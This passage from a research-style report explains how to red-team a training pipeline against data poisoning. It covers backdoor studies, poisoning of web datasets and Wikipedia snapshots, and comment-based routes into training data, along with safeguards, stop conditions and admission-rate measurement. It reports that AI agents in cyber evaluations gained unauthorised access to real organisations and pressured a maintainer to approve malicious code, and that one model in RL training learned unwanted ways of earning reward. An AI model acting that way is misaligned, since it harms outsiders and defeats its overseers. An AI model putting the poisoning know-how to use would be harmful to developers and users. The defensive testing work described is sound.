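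A skipped pretraining stage is harder to make up for. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem whether fine-tuning can stand in for pretraining in studies of poisoning, and a result from Zhang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it can. Earlier researchers had planted a harmful backdoor by fine-tuning and found that safety training didn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues used pretraining to plant a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, and they measured no increase in unsafe answers after ordinary post-training. The experiments differed in other ways, and the newer models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, so the stage at which the backdoor was planted isn't the only possible explanation. Still, a developer who had tested only the fine-tuned backdoor would have expected the pretrained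 one to survive too.

The form that takes the fewest resources is a discussion exercise, which security teams call a tabletop. The people who run the pipeline talk through an incident without injecting anything. NVIDIA's AI red team publishes several tabletop scenarios. In one, someone has left a store of production models open to the public and an intruder has changed some of the files. Participants work out who is responsible for the models and whether those people would know about a change.

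For the tool company, the scenario might be that a customer complains on Wednesday that she asked about a wrench and was told about a lighthouse keeper. Participants work out who receives the complaint, whether anyone can find the conversations that taught the model this, how long it would take to restore last week's version, and how the company would know that version is any better. Six people can do this in an afternoon. They may well discover that the company deletes its list of training conversations every Monday, which testing the model would not reveal. They can't determine through discussion whether 200 conversations are enough to plant the fact, however confident they are.

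It makes sense to hold the discussion first, because a full run without usable logs is mostly wasted. A staged run can then show roughly how much material the model needs, so a full run, if the company can afford one, starts from a sensible amount.

### Four scenarios

The same plan works for other contributors, with different details. The table sets out four, with a harmless marker for each.

| Scenario | Entry point | Marker | Expected safeguards | Evidence at each stage |
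|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Pages on a site the testers own | A false fact about an invented town | Vetting of sources, removal of duplicates, quality filters, a record of where each text came from | Crawl log; filter decision on each page; answers after pretraining and after every post-training stage |
| User ratings | The rating button, through ordinary accounts | The lighthouse keeper | Limits per account, a search for accounts that act alike, human review of a sample | Account and time of each rating; list of conversations kept; answers from the old and new versions |
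| Labelled data | A dataset published under an outside name, or a paid labeller's queue | An odd preference between two common baking methods | Several labellers per item, hidden checks, tests the publisher did not supply | Origin of each label; disagreements between labellers; preference rate before and after training |
| Code or model files | A code project or model page the testers own | An invented word after any question about an invented town | Signatures, trials in isolation, tests of behaviour as well as ability | Download log; fingerprint of the file at each step; ASR as downloaded and after the developer's own training |

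The safeguards for web text follow the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models. It recommends that organisations vet their sources, track where data came from and keep validating what they download. Continued validation matters because a page can change after someone has judged it safe. Testers can check whether validation catches such changes by publishing a plain page first and adding the marker later.

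The obvious safeguard for labelled data is to check whether a new dataset improves the model, but an attacker can exploit this check. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes datasets that plant a backdoor and also raise the model's score on a benchmark from the same publisher, which gives developers a reason to adopt them. The attack achieved both aims across three tasks and five scenarios. A realistic exercise therefore needs a useful dataset. If the testers offer 500 useless examples with a marker inside, the developer will reject them for that reason, and the testers will learn nothing about its defences.

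Testers should distinguish between model files that run malicious code when loaded and models with harmful behaviour trained into them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, in files that could run an attacker's code when someone loaded them. It recommends, among other measures, digital signatures, tools that look for backdoors or malicious code, and trials in an isolated environment. A signature proves that a file came from its publisher and was not altered on the way, but it will still be valid if the publisher trained the harmful behaviour into the model. In this scenario the testers are the publisher, so catching the behaviour depends on the scanning tools and the isolated trials.

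### What the existing guidance covers

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to question an entire plan, but that in AI it has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models. They would restore the wider form and keep model testing as one part of it. Their framework covers seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and several of their concerns are about updates. At the data stage, attackers can add harmful samples to the training set. At deployment, the team should test whether the company can go back to an earlier version. During maintenance, the team should examine the decision to retrain, since every update can bring new faults.

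They propose this but report no exercise that follows it. They also concede that methods from computer security may not transfer, because AI systems behave probabilistically. This is a problem for a retraining exercise. Someone who breaks into a network usually knows whether they got in, but Pallakonda and colleagues found that the same poisoned data can work with one seed and mostly fail with another.

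The best-known guidance documents each help with part of the plan. NIST's taxonomy supplies the vocabulary for describing the attacker. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. NVIDIA's team uses it, along with the older ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary computer networks, in the reconnaissance phase of its assessments. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a free guide to testing AI systems, from which testers can borrow individual checks. TIBER-EU offers the most on how to organise a secret test of a working business, but it was designed for intrusions into financial firms. The tool company can learn from a taxonomy or catalogue that poisoned ratings are a recognised danger, but it still has to work out for itself how many conversations to submit, what to measure afterwards and which result should worry it.

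Others have complained about the same gap more generally. Majumdar and colleagues cite earlier work that found no agreement on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the RAND Corporation has set out threats and defences for the theft of model weights but that no equivalent exists for tampering with a model, and they want NIST to write one.

Banerjee and Aarne's proposal is the closest thing to a published design. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist firms, starting from various levels of assumed access, would try to plant behaviours in models. The proposal separates these tasks because few teams can do both. One or two volunteer companies would take part in a pilot, more would join in the second year, and the detailed results would be secret. Most of this design is aimed at spies and insiders.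 An attacker who only publishes text or rates answers doesn't need to break in, as Banerjee and Aarne note for public pretraining data, so a company can test for this kind of attack without waiting for a government.

### Developers who plant their own markers

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset, so they could only approximate a commercial run. To learn more directly what happens at full scale, they proposed that developers deliberately put harmless backdoors into their large training runs at several rates and check which still work at the end of the pipeline. They credited the idea to two earlier publications, one of them *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. The developer pays for the training run anyway, so the extra cost is small, and other researchers get a model with a known backdoor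 on which to test detection methods.

At least two developers have since done the first part. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The team added two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words, one meant to make the model switch from English to French and the other from English to German. They scattered 25,600 examples of each trigger through pretraining and used each example once. On 1,000 test documents from a later web crawl, the smallest model switched language about 90% of the time and the largest 99%. The team also included 130 made-up facts but left studying them for later.

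These figures show that a model can learn a harmless marker during a training run of several trillion tokens. The team reports no comparison with a model that never saw the triggers. A control would be useful because Latin words might occasionally make a bilingual model switch out of English, although that effect could hardly explain the 99% figure. The team also does not say whether the triggers still worked after post-training.

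*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, describes a design for testing whether markers placed only in pretraining survive post-training that does nothing to reinforce them. One marker was a trigger that should make the model answer an English question in German, with 50 example conversations that each appeared twice. The others were false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. The Pokémon facts are more interesting because they compete with correct statements elsewhere in the training data. The appendix describing the design gives no results.

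Gaperon planted 25,600 examples per trigger, about a hundred times the 250 that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, and few outsiders could publish so many unnoticed. Apertus used only 100 exposures, the number at which the attack by Souly and colleagues failed. The Apertus team kept its numbers low to limit side effects, so if its German trigger doesn't work, that would be little evidence that an outsider who publishes three times as much would also fail. Neither project planted several different amounts, as Zhang and colleagues had asked, so a developer could add something new by doing this, starting with 250, 500 and 1,000 examples.

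Both teams put their examples directly into the training data, so both carried out staged runs. Neither tested whether a crawler would have collected the material from a stranger's website or whether a filter would have let it through.

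## How can the test avoid harming real users and other people's systems?

To test whether a crawler would collect a stranger's pages, testers have to publish false text on the open web, where anyone can copy it. If the developer runs its own crawler, the testers can serve the text only to that crawler. But many developers also train on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Once a false claim enters the archive, everyone who downloads that edition gets it, even if the testers delete the page the next day.

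The model can spread the material too. Suppose the tool company accidentally released the version that links the Orvane wrench to a lighthouse keeper, and it sometimes mentioned the lighthouse keeper when customers asked about other wrenches. Some customers would rate those conversations highly, and the next Sunday's run would collect those conversations, none of which would be on the testers' list of 200.

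A trained behaviour is also harder to remove than a file. The 200 conversations and the rest of the week's data all change the same weights, so the testers can't find the marker in the model and delete it. The dependable fix is to return to a checkpoint saved before the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company did this in February, after a model in RL training had learned unwanted ways of earning reward. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the behaviour and resumed from the earlier checkpoint. Further training on clean data is less dependable, since safety training has failed to remove at least one backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

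### The "hypocrite commits" affair

A test can wrong people even if no harmful change spreads. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an outsider could get faulty code into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can propose a kernel change, called a patch, by email, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it.

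Wu and Lu (2020) described their procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They found three minor bugs and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each. They presented each patch as a fix, but it also supplied the missing condition for a security hole elsewhere in the code. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers pointed out the fault, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and sent a correct one. The three faulty patches appeared only in emails.

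The researchers had not asked anyone's permission, and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that they had submitted the patches under false identities (quoted in Cook, 2021). When the researchers publicised the work in late 2020, a group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference that had accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the study had used the developers who reviewed the patches as human subjects.

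Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process rather than individuals and had collected no personal information. They had not applied to their university's ethics board beforehand because they didn't think the work counted as human research. The board reviewed it afterwards and agreed with them. They conceded that they had wasted the maintainers' time. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they and a colleague, Aditya Pakki, said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches.

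Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, reported that the conference's reviewers scored the paper in the top 5% of submissions. The dispute escalated in April 2021, when Pakki submitted a faulty patch from a different project. In a response quoted by LWN, a Linux news site, senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman treated the patch as another experiment on the kernel's reviewers. He banned contributions from the whole university. A few days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, saying they had done research on the kernel community without appropriate consent.

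None of the deliberately faulty code had reached the kernel, but the community had no reason to take the researchers' word for that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board had to re-review 435 code contributions linked to the university. Sharma reported in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that the work took more than 80 developers. Kroah-Hartman reversed 37 patches, which were honest mistakes from other projects. The board's list of the group's accounts was also incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added the address of a visiting student who had sent four more patches, none of which the maintainers had accepted.

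Wu and Lu's stop rule worked, and their claim that advance warning would have spoiled the test is reasonable. But they could have asked for permission from someone senior in the project who would not review the patches, or asked the maintainers to agree to a test at an unannounced time in the following year. Companies that send their own staff fake phishing emails do something similar. Wu and Lu could also have given that senior person a sealed list of every patch and account, which might have avoided much of the re-review.

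The developer can permit tests on its own systems and, within limits, its own staff, but it can't give permission on behalf of the maintainers of someone else's code project, the moderators of a forum or the employees of a labelling firm. If several labellers judge each item and the testers submit odd answers, honest labellers who disagree with them may get lower accuracy scores, and perhaps less work. The testers should arrange with the labelling firm to leave those items out of the scores.

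### Security tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, two organisations disclosed that tests of AI agents had affected outsiders who didn't know the tests were happening. Those tests measured hacking ability and involved no retraining, but the environment for a retraining test could fail in the same ways, because a pipeline that trains an agent also has to let the model act, both during RL and in the release checks.

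Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which a model has to find secret text on a practice network built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

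Anthropic listed several precautions that might have prevented this, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs as the tests ran, and setting limits in the instructions on where a model could look for the text. In one exercise, the fictional target company also had the same name as a real one.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, although it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

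In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September and now partly blames the models' reasoning and recklessness. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise, 10 of which led to unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a maintainer of a real open-source project came under pressure to approve malicious code and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that the outcome in several cases had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

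AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The instructions did not rule out actions against outsiders, and errors in some instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. AISI had no monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

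Stopping a test quickly can't make up for poor isolation if the test can release something that other people's computers download automatically. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious software package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time.

### Safeguards for a retraining test

A harmless marker limits the damage if the other safeguards fail. The tool company's marker is about a lighthouse keeper, so a customer who believes it won't get hurt. A false tightening torque for a real bolt would have been just as easy to score, but a customer might have followed it and been injured. The testers should still search for the name "Orvane" first, in case a small manufacturer already uses it.

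The test needs a separate copy of the pipeline, with its own storage and login keys, so that it can't write to production data or put a model into service. The copy should have no internet connection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify this before every evaluation when they run its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. The tool company's testers can check both restrictions on Sunday afternoon by trying to open an outside website and write to the production dataset from inside the copy. Both attempts should fail. If the model can use tools, its instructions should also state what is off limits. Anthropic recommends telling the model not to use the internet, rather than saying it has no internet access, because that may turn out to be false.

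A separate copy is not enough in this exercise, because the testers rate their conversations through the live service. Unless someone intervenes, Sunday's production run will collect the same 200 conversations and train on them. The testers therefore need an inventory that the production run can use as an exclusion list. The plan already calls for recording each conversation's text, account and time. The inventory also has to list every place a conversation was copied, such as backups and samples sent to reviewers, and every checkpoint trained on it.

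The deployment software should also block the altered model's release. A harmless marker would probably cause no regressions, so a pipeline as automatic as Cursor's would release the model by default. Having the software accept only versions signed with a key that the test copy doesn't have is safer than reminding colleagues, who may forget when they are busy.

The testers should also write down in advance what will end the exercise. For the tool company, reasonable stop conditions would be:

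- the marker turns up in production data or in an answer to a customer;
- the production run excludes any number of conversations other than 200;
- the test copy connects to anything outside itself;
- the logs stop, so that nobody can tell whether the other conditions have occurred;
- someone outside the company asks about the material.

Software can check the first four, and it should stop the run itself because staff may not see an emailed alert overnight. One of OpenAI's models was involved in the AISI incident, and the security news site CyberScoop reported that the company would review stop conditions and requests for internet access in outside tests of its models.

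One named person should have the authority to halt the exercise without asking anyone, and a deputy should have it when that person is unavailable. At the tool company, this could be the engineer who can stop a training run, provided the engineer isn't also responsible for getting a result. If two companies share the work, they should agree in writing on who checks the isolation, because the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was about that.

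Clean-up starts with the inventory. The testers close the accounts, delete the conversations and every copy, and delete the altered checkpoints or lock them away for later study. Someone else should then verify the work by searching all the production data for "Orvane" and "lighthouse", and by asking the next production model about the wrench. A made-up word like "Orvane" makes this search much easier. The search has to be complete. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It then searched some 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

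If the material has reached other people's systems, the testers can only ask for its removal and tell those affected. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users they had contacted. Agents in later runs had also found and used material that an earlier run left online, so testers who repeat an exercise need to clean up after each run.

### What a separate copy can't test

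The tool company's copy can show whether 200 conversations change the model, but it shows much less about how people would respond. Staff who know that an alert comes from a test system may not hurry, and a manager who approves a version that will never reach customers has little reason to read the results closely. The copy also can't show whether the team that looks for fake accounts would notice forty new customers who all praise the same wrench.

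AISI used to allow internet access in its tests by default to make them realistic. It still wants realistic tests, but it now requires a specific justification for internet access. The same rule would suit tests on a production pipeline. The testers should first be able to name a question they can answer only by testing the live system, and a decision that depends on the answer.

The question about fake accounts would qualify for a live test, and answering it doesn't require training on the planted data. The testers could use the live service for the trial of collection and filtering that precedes a staged run, then remove any planted conversations that pass the filters before Sunday's training. This would still be a test in production, but the worst likely outcome is some wasted staff time.

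Letting the production model itself train on the marker is harder to justify. A developer with one large pretraining run a year may not be able to afford an alternative, and it could reasonably go ahead if it has a checkpoint from before the material was added and is prepared to lose the training done since. This reasoning doesn't apply to the tool company, because its copy costs little.

Releasing the altered model to customers would teach the testers very little. By Monday evening they know how often the model mentions the lighthouse keeper, so on Tuesday they could learn only whether anybody complains and how the company responds. They could learn much of that from employees who have agreed to use an altered version for a week.

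## Do outside contributors get through data collection?

Suppose the tool company's altered model answers all 300 questions about the Orvane wrench without mentioning a lighthouse keeper. The testers can't tell from this whether a customer could change the assistant. The model may have trained on all 200 planted conversations and learned nothing from them, in which case a customer who submits more might succeed. A filter may have removed the conversations before training, which would suggest that the filter works. Or the collection job may have crashed on Sunday night, so the exercise tested nothing.

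To tell these cases apart, the testers need to know the admission rate, the share of submitted items that the training run uses. Many published experiments can't be used to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, put their poisoned documents straight into the pretraining data, so the rate was 100% by design.

### Records at each step

An item can disappear at any of several steps, and each step needs its own record.

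| Step | What to record | What testers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Text, account or page, and time of each item | Whether anyone sent the item |
| Storage | The developer's copy, with the time of collection | Whether collection missed the item or took an earlier version of it |
| Deduplication | Which items the software treated as copies, and which one it kept | Whether a missing item was a copy of one that survived |
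| Quality filtering | Every item's score, with the rule and its version | Which rule removed the item, and how narrowly the others passed |
| Sampling | The weight of each source and the items drawn | Whether a rule rejected the item or chance left it out |
| Training manifest | The items the run read, how often, and their final text | Whether the model trained on the sentence with the marker |

The training manifest lists the items used in the training run, which can differ from what the dataset contains. Developers draw more heavily on some sources than others, and they may cut long items to fit. If the claim about the lighthouse keeper comes at the end of a long conversation, the manifest could list the conversation even though the claim was cut. Testers should therefore search the final text as well as the manifest.

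*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls this kind of history lineage and argues that current tools capture only part of it. An outside source can change without notice, and a new retry setting in the collection software can alter a dataset even if the source and training code stay the same. Existing tracing tools also assume that each product has a single parent and is identical when rebuilt. But a trained model often has several parents, and repeating the training run never produces quite the same model, so nobody can recover a missing record that way.

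### Where the 200 conversations went

All 200 ratings reach the live service's log, but the production run excludes them. The test copy uses the same log, and its records show what happens to the ratings after they are logged.

| Step | Before | After | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 200 | 170 | 15.0% |
| Deduplication | 170 | 140 | 17.6% |
| Quality filtering and sampling | 140 | 120 | 14.3% |

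The admission rate is 120/200, or 60%. The detailed logs could easily show that some of the other 80 conversations were lost for reasons unrelated to safeguards, so the rate alone doesn't establish that three safeguards each stopped about one conversation in six. Suppose the collection job timed out and missed 24 conversations, a limit on ratings per account stopped 6, deduplication removed 30, the quality filter removed 12, and the random sample the company trains on happened to leave out 8. In that case, 32 of the 80 would have been lost to the timeout and random sampling rather than to safeguards.

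The timeout shouldn't count as a defense, since the job may finish next Sunday. Random sampling reduces the number of planted conversations, but it removes honest ones at the same rate. The account limit, deduplication and the quality filter removed the other 48 of the 80 lost conversations.

Even those 48 need to be compared with ordinary conversations from the same week. If the quality filter usually removes 9% of ordinary conversations, its removal of 12 out of 140 planted ones (8.6%) is no evidence that it recognises planted text. If deduplication usually removes 2%, the 17.6% it removed here is a real difference and accounts for most of the pipeline's success against planted conversations. But the colleague who wrote them may have repeated himself, and more of a different set of 200 might get through.

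The order of the steps also affects the result, because a later filter never receives what an earlier one removed. Testers can run each filter separately on all 200 conversations, without any training, to see whether the quality filter could have caught the copies by itself.

The company has failed this part of the test because the filter removed fewer than the 190 conversations the plan required. The 120 that got through are more than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn a planted behaviour in one experiment, so if the company's model does not learn the planted behaviour, the reason is probably its training rather than data collection.

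If none of the 200 items had got through, the true admission rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%, since (1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes that the items pass or fail independently, but a single rule often removes a whole batch.

### Data that changes after someone has checked it

The tool company collects its own data, but many developers start from datasets that other people publish. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider with little money could reliably get material into those datasets, and they found two weaknesses.

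In split-view poisoning, an outsider changes the image at a web address after a dataset's publisher has recorded it. The publisher of a large image dataset usually distributes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Users who then download the dataset train on an image the publisher never saw. In 2023, it would have cost $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an outsider could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then.

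To test whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests for a year. Their servers returned a "not found" error for every image, and each site carried a notice offering to return the domain to its former owner. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for a dataset, across all six domains, and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found nothing malicious.

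Researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The model they trained on it misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

The second weakness, frontrunning, involves scheduled copies of a site. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and developers train on the snapshot rather than the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies a page before they fix it, the vandalised version stays in that snapshot permanently. The process went through articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour.

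"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how many malicious Wikipedia edits would end up in a snapshot of the site, using 18 months of public edit history and making no edits. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the snapshot has copied the article, or so early that someone reverses it first. With the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

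This figure is an admission rate. If someone edited every English Wikipedia article once, at the right moment, about one edit in fifteen would survive. People often quote it as the share of English Wikipedia that an outsider could modify, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and bans would probably prevent anyone from editing every article. The poisoning budget that Zhang and colleagues based on the figure therefore looks too high. The estimate may be too low for an outsider targeting only a few articles, because it allows only one attempt per article. Smaller editions were often more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

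The researchers proposed a fix for each weakness. For image lists, the publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. The downloader then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops the attack completely but also discards a lot of legitimate data. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched, apparently mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

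Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, so this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

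Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them, but three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had none. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that it changed its snapshots.

### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern pretraining set. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). Most of the rest comes from general web crawls, and strangers can comment on many of those pages.

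Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach training, without posting any on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the comments with short texts of their own, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's published filters.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
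| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.13%. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

However, the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, the great majority of which have no comments. Nobody can submit a comment to those pages, so an admission rate should exclude the first row. Without it, about 4% of comments on crawled pages get through, or eight out of 200. Spam filters and moderators, which the simulation left out, would lower this figure, and it would differ for a developer with a different pipeline.

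The largest loss in the table came from rules about length and repetition, and the next largest from a filter that removes other languages. None of the losses came from a defence against poisoning. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with the planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Deduplication had no effect, presumably because each comment was a small part of an otherwise different page. It was the most useful step at the tool company, so testers can't assume that a safeguard that works on one route will work on another.

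Almost no online advertisements got through data collection. Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so their text never reaches the filters.

### Outsiders who have tried it

Outsiders have also tried to influence live systems. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive tweets after exchanges with hostile users, which led the company to shut it down after 16 hours online. Tay shows that a system responding to public input can go wrong quickly, but it is weaker evidence about retraining because the account doesn't establish whether the users changed the model itself or only the text it was responding to.

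A more recent campaign directly targets training data. Poison Fountain, a service released in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners who object to AI crawlers can redirect those crawlers to it. Other tools, known as tarpits, lead crawlers through endless generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Reddit users disagree about whether any of this works. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 11 discussions in which participants claimed that the output would get past training filters and 16 in which participants expected the filters to remove it.

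The researchers then traced the output and found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three public addresses running such tools. One tarpit page, captured in early 2025, had also reached FineWeb, a filtered dataset released for pretraining. These 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in other experiments, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, while the errors from Poison Fountain vary from document to document. Nobody has shown that these errors changed a model.

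The study also indicates what filters miss. Three people checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output and found at least one error, such as broken logic or a made-up fact, in 68% of them. The researchers ran the code samples through the published filters for StarCoder2, an open coding model, as if someone had uploaded them to a public code site. The filters kept 93.6%, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They test whether code has a normal form, not whether it is correct. Similarly, the tool company's quality filter can detect a badly written conversation, but it would need a way to check whether the Orvane wrench exists to reject a well-written conversation about that made-up product.

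Six language models used as reviewers did poorly at finding Poison Fountain's errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the human judgements ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the three people agreed with one another at 0.92.

Developers can also filter by where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flagging comments that appear between one crawl and the next. Developers would lose some legitimate text with all three methods, since most commenters aren't trying to poison anything.

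### Learned or looked up?

A planted claim can appear in an answer even if the model was never trained on it, because many assistants search a collection of documents, or the web, and add what they find to the prompt. Cesarano and Monperrus call such a document collection a retrieval corpus and point out that its owner can update it separately from the model.

Suppose the tool company's assistant can search customer reviews. Someone who posts a review about the lighthouse keeper on Wednesday morning could change the assistant's answers by the afternoon, four days before the next training run. To check for this, the testers can ask the new model their questions with search off and ask last week's model the same questions with search on. Last week's model never trained on the planted conversations, so if it mentions the lighthouse keeper, the mention must have come from a document it retrieved.

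Where an answer came from also affects how to fix it. If it came from search, deleting the review fixes it, but going back to an earlier model doesn't. Logs of which documents the assistant used for each answer would show the source in most cases, but Cesarano and Monperrus say that mainstream software for running models doesn't keep records that detailed.

### Tracers, and how they interfere

A tracer is something distinctive in an item that lets testers find the item again. The simplest is a unique string, such as a random code of twenty characters, which takes seconds to search for. But it looks like rubbish, so a filter may remove the item. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, which can remove the string. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of false claims kept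 their meaning.

A made-up fact, like the origin of the Orvane wrench, is more durable because it reads like ordinary text. Testers can look for it both in the data and in the model's answers, but the search takes more work because a rewritten version might use different words, such as "the man who kept the lighthouse". A data watermark is a faint pattern spread over many items, such as a slight preference for certain words. It changes each item very little, but testers can detect it only statistically, so they can't tell which 120 of the 200 conversations got through.

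Any of these can change the result it is supposed to measure. A strange code may lower a conversation's quality score and make the filter look stricter than it is. A different code in every conversation may make near-copies less alike, so deduplication looks weaker than it is.

Within its own pipeline, the tool company can avoid most of this by keeping an identification number next to each conversation rather than in the text, which the filters process. A hash of the text is less reliable because removing a single space changes it. On the open web, testers can't control how other people store the text, so they have to put the tracer inside it. To measure the tracer's effect, they can also submit a set of pages without one, find those pages again by web address, and compare the two admission rates. Suppose 30 of 50 plain pages get through, but only 12 of 50 pages with a tracer do. The pipeline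 would have stopped about 20 of the pages with a tracer anyway, so the tracer accounts for about 18 of the 38 losses, nearly half of the apparent protection.

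## How can testers show that the injected data caused the behaviour?

Of the 200 planted conversations, 120 reached the tool company's training run. If the new model tells customers that the Orvane wrench was named after a lighthouse keeper, those conversations are the obvious explanation, but the testers need control runs to prove it.

The testers train six models in their isolated copy of the pipeline. All six start from last week's model and use the same week's data, learning rate and software. Three runs include the 120 planted conversations. The three control runs have 120 ordinary conversations in their place, so every run is the same length. Before training starts, the testers raise the number of questions about the wrench from the planned 300 to 500. They keep the threshold at 5%, which is now 25 answers. The three models trained on the planted conversations give the false fact in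 58, 61 and 61 of their 500 answers, while the control models never give it.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Rival explanation it removes | At the tool company |
|---|---|---|
| A run without the planted items | The model would have made the claim anyway | 120 ordinary conversations take their place |
| A run with neutral items of equal number and length | Any 120 conversations about an invented tool would teach the model to make up stories about names | The same conversations, with the lighthouse keeper replaced by a remark about the handle |
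| Prompts without the trigger | The model brings up lighthouse keepers everywhere | Questions about the company's real wrenches |
| Prompts with a similar but wrong trigger | The model reacts to any unfamiliar name | Questions about an "Orvale" wrench |
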